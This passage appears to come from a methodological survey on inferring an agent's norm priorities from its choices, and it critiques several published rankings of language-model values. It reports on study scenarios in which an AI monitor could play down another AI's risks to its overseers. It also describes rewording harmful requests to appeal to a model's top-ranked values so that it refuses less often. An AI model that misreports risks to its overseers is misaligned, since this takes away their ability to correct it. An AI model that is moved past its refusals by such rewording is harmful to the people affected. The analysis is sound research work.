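In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz take a robot's norms as given and infer their weights from what it does. Kasenberg describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Combine a model of the environment with a record of where each norm stands, so that the best next action depends only on the current combined state.
2. Estimate from the observed behaviour how often the agent takes each action in each state.
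3. For a trial set of weights, compute the behaviour with the lowest expected cost. A norm's cost depends on how many time steps one would have to delete from a run for the rest of it to comply.
4. Measure the gap between the computed and the observed behaviour by their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
5. Adjust the weights to narrow the gap, and repeat.

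The observer doesn't have to list the options, and the method allows for chance events such as a person wandering into the room. But the method needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, and the time and memory needed for the planning in step 3 grow exponentially with the number of norms.

Many sets of weights usually fit equally well, because doubling every weight changes no choice and each choice only limits the weights. Going by the figures that Kasenberg and Scheutz report for the robot's options, if its cleaning weight is 1 and its damage weight is 200, it would make the same choices about the puddle, the glass and the phone call with any injury weight above about 1,600. The interruption weight could be anything up to about 126.

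An interruption weight below 1 would put cleaning above interruption, so the weights, like the ranking conditions, don't settle the order of these two norms. A single set of numbers doesn't show this, but the observer can instead report limits on the ratios between weights. For example, the observer can infer from the phone call that damage weighs more than 100 times as much as one time step of dirt, which an ordering cannot express.

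### Ranking norms but ignoring small differences

An agent can also keep a strict ranking while ignoring small differences on each norm. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models decision-makers such as doctors this way. A doctor comparing two treatments might look first at how well they work and consider side effects only if the difference in effectiveness is negligible.

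In their model, each objective has a score, a threshold ε and a consistency parameter α. If one option scores d higher than another on an objective, the agent counts it as significantly better with probability

1/(1 + e^(−α(d − ε))).

This probability exceeds one half only when d is greater than ε. If the agent finds no significant difference in either direction, it moves on to the next objective. When α is very large and ε very small, the agent in the model follows strict priority without error. With only one objective and no threshold, the model becomes the logistic model behind Bradley–Terry scores.

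Hüyük and colleagues infer the scoring functions, thresholds and order from pairwise preferences, rather than starting with a list of objectives to put in order. This suits an observer who doesn't know an agent's norms, but the fitted functions may not correspond to any norm the agent would recognise.

Thresholds can produce a loop even when the ranking never changes. Suppose a robot ranks injury above cleaning but ignores differences in risk of 1 in 1,000 or less:

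| Plan | Risk of injury | Dirty rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| C | 2 in 1,000 | 0 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because the risks are nearly the same and the rooms are cleaner. But it prefers A to C, because a difference of 2 in 1,000 is too large to ignore. An observer who marks every difference in risk with a W or an L will find no ordering that fits. Marking the small differences with an e removes the contradiction, and injury still ranks above cleaning.

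### Priorities that change with the situation

People's judgements about driving give some evidence on both assumptions. The preferences against which Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook come from a dataset called Reasonable Crowd, which covers 92 driving scenarios. They also compared the rulebook with models that the dataset's creators had trained on these preferences:

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
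|---|---|
| One ordering of the rule groups | 80.9% |
| One ordering, with tuned rule thresholds | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| A separate ordering for each scenario | 86.0% |
| Median annotator | about 84% |

Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so it is close to an additive model. Its result differs from the single ordering's by less than either margin of error, about two percentage points. The two methods also measured the rules differently. These results therefore don't show whether people rank driving rules or weigh them.

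Using a separate ordering for each scenario gives a larger gain, but Chang and colleagues chose each one from 24 possibilities (they kept the safety-critical rules on top and rearranged the other four groups) and scored it on the same preferences they had used to choose it. A fairer test would choose the ordering using some of a scenario's preferences and score it on the rest.

A badly defined norm can also make priorities seem to change. Chang and colleagues suggest that annotators didn't want the car to swerve away from approaching pedestrians because the pedestrians, not the car, had closed the gap. If the distance rule applied only when the car closed the gap, the original ordering might fit. An observer should try correcting the norm in this way before concluding that the ordering has changed.

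But some changes of priority are deliberate. An ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic, so Chang and colleagues let its rulebook rank progress above road rules that bind other cars. If the observer can recognise the relevant contexts, the simplest solution is to learn a separate ordering for each. With ten norms, 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the counting bound rises from 182 observations to 333 for two contexts and about 1,540 for ten.

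Priorities can also depend on the norms themselves. Hüyük and colleagues describe lexicographic preference trees, in which the comparison on higher-priority attributes determines which attribute the agent considers next. Suppose the robot always checks injury first. If both options prevent an injury, it ranks damage above interruption. If somebody will be hurt whatever it does, it ranks interruption above damage, to avoid disturbing someone calling an ambulance. Observing the robot only on days when nobody is hurt would not reveal the second ranking.

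Such trees need much more data. A tree for n yes-or-no norms has two branches below its top norm, one for when both options keep that norm and one for when both violate it. The other norms can be arranged differently in each branch, so the number of trees is n times the square of the number for n − 1 norms. Four norms have 24 orderings but 576 trees, so the counting bound rises from 62 observations to 94. With ten norms, it rises from 182 to about 5,200.

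Fewer observations are needed when dependencies are limited. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, studied a related model in which the preferred value of one attribute can depend on the values of others, as when a diner prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the VC dimension is 1,023 without a limit on these dependencies. If each of n attributes may depend on at most k others, they prove a lower bound of (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1, which for ten attributes is 19 when k = 1 and 35 when k = 2. These figures are only a guide for norms, because keeping a norm is always better than violating it and only its importance changes.

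### Ties, incomparable norms and missing data

A record that doesn't put two norms in order can reflect three different facts. The agent may treat the norms as equally important, it may have no way of ranking them, or it may have a definite ranking that the observer hasn't seen, perhaps because the norms never conflict. Further tests can help to tell these apart:

| | If the observer stages the conflict | If one option becomes slightly better |
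|---|---|---|
| Tied norms | The agent picks either option, or a lower norm decides | The agent picks the improved option |
| Incomparable norms | The agent may hesitate, refuse or choose inconsistently | The agent may remain undecided |
| Missing data | The agent keeps the norm it ranks higher | The agent still keeps that norm under strict priority |

For norms that are tied or incomparable, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the two models, with strict priority between levels of importance and numerical weights within each level. A gang effect could then occur among norms on the same level, but no number of lower-level norms could override a higher-level one.

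*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formally distinguishes indifference from inner conflict. In its model, a person has several priorities with weights that add up to 1. When the person compares two options, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If the total evidence on both sides is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference between the sides is too small a share of it, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, the person has a clear preference.

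Suppose a robot decided in this way, with weights of 0.51 for injury, 0.25 for damage, 0.16 for interruption and 0.08 for cleaning, and with both thresholds at 0.25:

| Conflict | Total evidence | Difference as a share of the total | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage | 0.76 | 34% | Prefers to prevent injury |
| Damage or interruption | 0.41 | 22% | Conflicted |
| Interruption or cleaning | 0.24 | 33% | Indifferent |

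If the robot had to answer every time and always chose the heavier norm, the observer would record the familiar ordering of all four norms. The observer could not tell from this record that only one of these three answers reflected a clear preference.

Flanigan and Si simulated how forced answers affect a program that learns the weights. They drew 40 random sets of weights for five priorities. The simulated person settled undecided cases by tossing a coin, by following the most important priority that gave a clear answer, or by favouring whichever candidate was most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When the person followed the most important priority, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. Someone who uses strict priority only to break deadlocks can therefore look more committed to it than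 they are.

The learned weights still led to good decisions, losing between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the available value on average and between 17 and 39 per cent in the worst decision. Forced answers are therefore less of a problem for an observer who wants to predict routine choices than for one who wants to know the weights or avoid a rare but serious mistake.

Letting people report indecision made learning faster in most of the simulations. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers under ideal conditions and 0.34 for a program that discarded undecided cases. A single "undecided" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for conflict and indifference. The simulations assume that people report indecision accurately, but real people might use the extra answer to avoid thinking.

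There is some evidence that such indecision is common. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 interviews in which people compared possible kidney recipients. Eighteen transcripts showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or admitting that the choice was hard.

### Norms about the whole pattern of choices

Flanigan and Si also show that single comparisons can't reveal some priorities. Suppose a rule has to give each of two equally valuable goods to one of two people, and an egalitarian wants each person to get one. The egalitarian can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. If the two possible recipients of the second good count equally, the evidence for giving the first good to one person cancels the evidence for giving it to the other.

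This holds however much the person cares about equality. Suppose they also slightly favour one of the two people, who is a relative. A program that learns from the person's separate answers will detect only the family preference and give both goods to the relative, which is nearly the worst result by the person's own standards.

The robot could have such a norm, for example one against always interrupting the same person. Whether that norm favours speaking during a given phone call depends on whom the robot has interrupted before. An observer who treats each call as a separate situation may therefore see inconsistent choices. Comparing whole days instead of single calls would reveal the norm, but the list of options would be much longer.

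### Apparent and genuine loops

If an agent's priorities really form a loop, no ordering can describe them. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can happen in language models. It proposes representing a model's priorities as a graph whose points are instructions or values. An arrow runs from one point to another if the model's output distribution favours the first when the two conflict in a given context. The arrows may change with the user, the conversation or the information available. For example, a model might put creativity above factual accuracy for a creative writer and do the reverse for a researcher.

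Tang and colleagues' graph can represent loops, which a ranking cannot, but this does not show that any model has loops. They argue from examples and report no experiment that measures one. They also leave open how to measure which value an output favours, and different measures could produce different arrows in the graph.

Merging choices from different contexts into one graph can produce a loop even if the model ranks the norms consistently within each context. For example, a model might put creativity above accuracy in a story, accuracy above brevity in a research report, and brevity above creativity in a text message.

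Differences in violation size can have the same effect. With the original robot's weights and no discounting, damage outweighs one interruption, one interruption outweighs one time step of dirt, and 201 time steps of dirt outweigh damage. An observer who recorded only which norm the robot kept would draw a loop, although the robot added up the same four weights every time.

To establish that a loop is genuine, an observer therefore has to test all three pairs in the same context, with the same degree of violation for each norm. The observer also has to repeat each test, because if each answer is right 80 per cent of the time, three answers about three strictly ranked norms form a loop 16 per cent of the time by chance. Rewording the situations and swapping the order of the options would help to rule out systematic errors. If the loop remains after these checks, any ranking of the three norms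 would misreport at least one of the agent's settled choices, so the observer should report the three pairwise results instead.

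## Three rankings of language-model values examined

Researchers have published several rankings of the values behind language models' answers. The three examined here cover 3,302, 16 and ten values. A value in such a ranking favours one answer over another, as a norm does, so we can use the earlier methods for norms to check how much of the ranking the data support. The designs and scores come from the studies. The counts of adjacent pairs, remaining orderings and questions needed come from applying those methods to the designs.

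### 3,302 values and 43,960 questions

The largest ranking is in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, by a researcher who signs as Tim. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) collected the data it uses for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, to find gaps in AI companies' written rules for their models. They started with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues, in *Values in the Wild*, had found in real conversations with the model Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a trade-off between the two values in each pair. They also produced versions of each request slanted towards one value or the other.

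Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and an automated grader placed the models' answers on the scale for both values. Tim treated 43,960 of the requests as contests between two values and fitted Bradley–Terry scores for each model, adding a term to account for slanted wording.

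The 3,302 values in these contests form 5,449,951 pairs. The questions test at most 0.8 per cent of these pairs, and possibly less, because several versions of a request can test the same pair. Any ordering of the values has 3,301 adjacent pairs, and about 27 of these would have been tested if the tested pairs were a random draw. For the other 3,270 or so, the published order would rest entirely on how the two values did against other values.

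Chains of answers could fill some of the gaps if a model followed one strict ordering without error. With randomly drawn pairs, they would settle most pairs of values more than about 700 places apart but few pairs less than 300 places apart. Roughly a third of all pairs would remain unsettled.

Binary insertion could sort 3,302 values with a manageable number of questions, at most 35,529, if the model never erred and the observer chose each question based on earlier answers. An observer who drew pairs at random would need about 47 million, on average, to see every pair of values that are adjacent in the ranking.

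Zhang, Sleight and colleagues selected the 43,960 questions from a pool of more than 410,000 because the twelve models disagreed strongly about them, and then thinned out similar ones. Conflicts that nearly every model settles the same way are therefore scarce in the data. The selection also exaggerates differences between models, which may partly explain why Tim found a negative correlation between Claude's and Grok's values. Requests about serious biological and chemical risks are scarce too, because the models used to write requests often refused to write these.

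One of Tim's examples shows how a third norm can decide a conflict between two others. A user who claims to be helping the police with a child-abuse case asks how to recover deleted files, a request that sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and referred the user to the police. The grader gave this answer 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. If the higher score decides the ranking, legal justice wins, although the answer did little for either value. Claude may have declined out of caution about explaining forensic methods to a stranger, which neither score measures.

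### How well the large ranking predicts

Tim tested the scores by fitting them 50 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the questions, and checking whether the higher-scoring value won the contests in those questions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

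The scores clearly capture something about how Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank values. But two values picked at random from this list are 1,101 places apart on average, so the test mostly checks pairs that are far apart. A ranking could pass it with thousands of neighbouring values in the wrong order. The low figures for o3 and o4-mini are also hard to interpret, because these models may rank the values differently from one context to the next, or they may have only weak preferences, in which case no ranking would predict much better.

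Tim also tested the scores in longer conversations, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system probes another. He tested four models on 20 pairs of values, chosen because the scores predicted clear preferences and large differences between models. One pair was "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". Grok-4's scores for these differ by 7.10, which implies it favours dramatic craft 99.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's differ by 1.73, which implies 85 per cent. The preferences shown in the conversations matched the scores more often than chance in most models, though less often in GPT-4.1-mini, where the gaps were smaller.

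The ranking did not help to predict refusals. Tim took requests that models might or might not refuse and reworded them to appeal to values that a model ranks highly. For example, Grok-4 ranks "academic excellence" highly, so Tim added remarks about doing well in a calculus exam to a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers. Overall, the models refused the reworded requests as often as the originals. Only Grok-4 refused less often, and only on one set of questions, which could be chance.

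Tim suggests that training has given the models something like hard rules about refusal, which override other values. Strict priority would produce this pattern if a norm against answering such requests ranked above all the values in the added remarks. A very large weight on that norm would produce the same pattern.

Tim concludes only that if the scores predict a model's held-out answers well and two values have very different scores, the model probably puts one above the other in a wide range of situations. The data support this conclusion, but not reading the list as 3,302 distinct ranks.

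### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked far fewer values. Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, contains 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, listed the values that support each action and sorted those values into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. People checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the listed values supported the actions, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

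Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so there are 25 dilemmas for every pair. The counting bound implies that, even if a fifth of a model's choices were wrong, 1,684 randomly drawn dilemmas would be enough to find an ordering that predicts 90 per cent of the true ordering's choices, with 95 per cent confidence. The dataset is therefore large enough, and the problem is how the ranking uses each choice.

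When a model chooses an action, every value that supports it gets a win and every value that supports the other action gets a loss. Elo scores then turn the wins and losses into a ranking. In one dilemma, an AI system monitors another AI that provides healthcare to vulnerable people but may be deceptive and dangerous. It can play down the risks in its report, which keeps the service running, or report them accurately. Chiu and colleagues list these values:

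| Action | Care | Protection | Professionalism | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play down the risks | supports | supports | – | – |
| Report accurately | – | supports | supports | supports |

Suppose a model reports accurately and protection supports both actions equally. Protection then gets an e, and the ranking condition is that professionalism or truthfulness outranks care. Two thirds of all orderings satisfy that condition. But if each winning value is counted as beating every losing one, professionalism and truthfulness both beat care and protection, and protection also beats care. Only one ordering in 12 fits all these results, and the choice alone doesn't establish any of them.

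Giving protection an e is also a guess. In the original list, one action protects the patients who need care now and the other protects people over the long term. The model may have decided by weighing these against each other, but a ranking of the 16 classes cannot represent that conflict because both belong to the class "protection".

Over many dilemmas, some of the unearned wins and losses will cancel out, but not if two values repeatedly appear on the same side. Suppose the vacuum-cleaning robot vacuums up broken glass ten times to prevent injuries and once leaves a puddle alone to avoid damage. Cleaning gets ten wins over avoiding damage and one loss to it, so the scores would rank cleaning higher, although the robot ranks avoiding damage above cleaning and vacuumed the glass because of the injury norm.

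An observer could avoid this by keeping each list of values as a ranking condition and searching for the ordering that contradicts the fewest choices. With 16 values, a computer can run the exact method in a few seconds because there are only 65,536 groups of values to check.

The Elo rankings still correlate with performance on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy, respect and truthfulness higher tended to do better on the test, and those that ranked care higher tended to do worse. Chiu and colleagues found such correlations for six of the 16 values, compared with about one expected by chance. The rankings can therefore summarize which values tend to accompany a model's choices, and may help to flag risky models.

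The ranking is less suited to predicting how a particular conflict will be resolved, partly because the ranks depend on who is affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the choice affected people than when it affected other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. "Justice towards people" and "justice towards AI systems" may need to be treated as separate norms.

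### What happens when models may decline to choose

Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which of two values mattered more. The resulting rankings bore little relation to those from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, although it came first in their dilemma choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this mismatch comes from forcing models to choose. They gave 24 models the same kinds of questions, but in some conditions also let them answer that the two options were equal or that it depended.

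They measured agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

| Direct questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher for many models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

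For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement between the stated ranking and the ranking inferred from dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose in the direct questions. The dilemmas were the same in both conditions, so the change came from the direct questions alone. Forcing the model to choose when it had no clear preference had apparently distorted its stated ranking.

Letting models decline in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, because many of them then declined most of the time. Two versions of a small Mistral model declined in nearly every dilemma. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out when they built the rankings, so the few remaining choices determined the order of all 16 values. The low agreement in this condition is therefore weak evidence about whether models act on the values they state. The frequent declining does suggest that many forced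 choices in the original dilemmas reflected weak preferences or none, a problem that Flanigan and Si's simulations also showed.

A model with firm priorities can also sensibly answer "It depends" if the dilemma leaves out a fact that matters. To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to add the missing fact and ask again.

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to make the models follow their stated rankings. They put each model's ranking in its instructions and told it to find the highest-ranked value on each side and choose the action with the higher one, a rule close to strict priority. These instructions rarely brought the two rankings closer together, and for the Claude models they consistently moved them further apart.

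The models may have ignored the instruction, but the result doesn't prove it. Even a model that obeyed perfectly could get an Elo ranking that differs from the stated one, because lower values on the winning side are credited with wins that were due to a higher one. The instruction also doesn't cover dilemmas where the same value is highest on both sides, as protection could be in the healthcare dilemma. Under full strict priority, the choice would then depend on the next value. A more direct test would count how often the model followed the stated ranking in the dilemmas that the ranking does settle.

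### Ten values on two separate axes

The smallest of the three rankings covers the ten basic values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten language models on conflicts between them. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides, and the researchers tested only pairs that the theory treats as opposed:

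| Value | Tested against |
|---|---|
| Power | Universalism, benevolence |
| Achievement | Universalism, benevolence |
| Self-direction | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Stimulation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Hedonism | Conformity, tradition |

The researchers tested 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values. They left out hedonism against security because, in their reading of the theory, hedonism mainly conflicts with conformity and tradition. For each pair they wrote three scenarios, and GPT-4o turned each scenario into five versions of a question. In one scenario, which sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse.

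The table is also a conflict graph with two separate parts. Power, achievement, universalism and benevolence conflict only with one another, and so do the other six values. No question compares values from different parts, so no chain of answers can connect them. The choices therefore cannot determine which value ranks higher in any of the 24 pairs that span the two parts, such as security and universalism, however many questions the models answer.

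The number of distinguishable classes is the number of acyclic orientations, which can be counted separately for each part:

1. The four values form a ring, which has 14.
2. A complete three-by-three crossing of the other six would have 230. Merging hedonism and security in that crossing leaves a graph with 78, so removing the line between them lowers the count to 230 − 78 = 152.
3. Any result for one part can go with any result for the other, so there are 14 × 152 = 2,128 classes.

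Ten values have 3,628,800 orderings, so a class contains about 1,700 on average. The smallest classes contain 210, because a list of four values and a list of six can be merged in 210 ways without changing the order within either list.

Adding the missing test of hedonism against security would raise the number of classes from 2,128 to 3,220. Adding any single test across the two parts instead would double it to 4,256. An observer who already knew the order within each part could complete the ordering with at most nine questions across the parts, provided they were answered without error.

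### What the scores for the ten values measure

The study nevertheless gives two models complete rankings from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2's ranking puts security first, universalism second and hedonism last. These rankings come from a different kind of evidence. GPT-4o read each answer and rated, from 1 to 6, how much its author resembled someone who holds a given value as a core principle. The researchers then subtracted the model's overall average from these ratings and averaged the results for each value.

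Security ranks above universalism because GPT-5.2 sounded more like someone who values security when asked about security than like a universalist when asked about universalism. The questions also set the two values against different alternatives and never against each other, so the results are a weak basis for ranking one above the other.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues designed their scores to show how the expression of each value changes with context, not to find one fixed ordering. They argue that a single profile is at best a partial summary of a model's values. They therefore compare each value's score across conditions, which does not require a conflict between the two parts of the graph.

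The changes were large. In one experiment, the models answered as a supporter of a value, as an opponent of it, and without an assigned role. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest for the supporter, lower without a role and lowest for the opponent. In another experiment, a prompt told the models that delay would cause disaster and that they had to pick one value immediately. The score for security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points, and the score for hedonism fell in all ten, by an average of 0.47.

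The scores under pressure are relative to the average of all ten values, so if one value's score rises, others must fall even if the model expresses those values as strongly as before. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other (about 0.75 in both cases). This is adequate for averages but less so for small gaps between neighbours in a ranking.

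The results are also evidence against using one ordering for every context. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a particular value as supreme, that value moved to first place every time, even when it was power or hedonism, which had been near the bottom. An observer reporting a model's ranking would need to say which instructions the model was following.

### Predicting pairs that nobody tested

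All three rankings use scores to fill gaps in the data. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tested a similar approach by predicting the results for pairs of values that they had kept out of the data. They used ten values, including honesty, privacy and helpfulness, and five language models small enough for them to read the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

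Their method assumes that every value has a position on a shared internal scale, and that the difference between two positions predicts which value an answer will preserve. Differences then add up. This is a stronger assumption than a priority ordering, which has no distances. Suppose the results for tested pairs were:

- Honesty is 2 points above wellbeing.
- Wellbeing is 3 points above autonomy.
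- Privacy is 4 points above autonomy.

Honesty and privacy both rank above autonomy, but no chain of preferences leads from one to the other, so an ordering alone cannot rank them against each other. Distances can: honesty is 5 points above autonomy and privacy is 4, which puts honesty 1 point above privacy. Bradley–Terry scores fill gaps in the same way.

In Che and Wu's full method, the prediction also depends on the activations during a particular answer, so a value's position does not fix its priority across requests. The experiments therefore test whether different conflicts share an internal structure more than they test whether a model has one ranking. In many of the experiments, the model's instructions also specified which value should come first.

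The researchers tested 16 pairs and predicted each suitable pair from the others without using any of its results. They measured success by the chance that the method scores an answer that preserves one value higher than an answer that preserves the other. The averages for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy, the method did nearly as well as one trained on the pair itself.

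The shared scale did worse on conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. It seems mainly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting somebody, and it is less informative about which kind of protection comes first. The models' own preferences were also less clear in these conflicts. In the three Qwen models, 81 per cent of answers to the original ten pairs clearly favoured one value, compared with 46 per cent for the six protective pairs that Che and Wu added later.

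Those six pairs were a harder test because Che and Wu had made predictions for them from the first ten alone. Taken as a conflict graph, the first ten pairs connect all ten values but distinguish only 960 classes of orderings, so most of the predictions had to come from the assumption about distances. The method correctly put avoiding manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but it wrongly put both honesty and fairness above privacy.

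Privacy and fairness each appeared in only one of the ten pairs, so a single result fixed the position of each. Resampling the requests did not expose the mistake. In one Qwen model, 88 per cent of the samples gave the same wrong order for honesty and privacy, and in a Mistral model 85 per cent did. An observer who used that agreement to measure confidence would have been fairly sure of a false priority. Adding the protective pairs to the data improved the results.

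Connections between values are necessary for this method but don't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers tested transparency and compliance only against helpfulness, so when they held out either pair, the method had no basis for predicting the result. The ten Schwartz values have a larger version of the same problem. Their conflict graph has two parts with no tested pair linking them, so one could move every value in one part up or down the scale by any fixed amount without changing the fit to a single choice. To learn whether a model puts security above universalism, a researcher would have to test a conflict between a value in one part and a value in the other.
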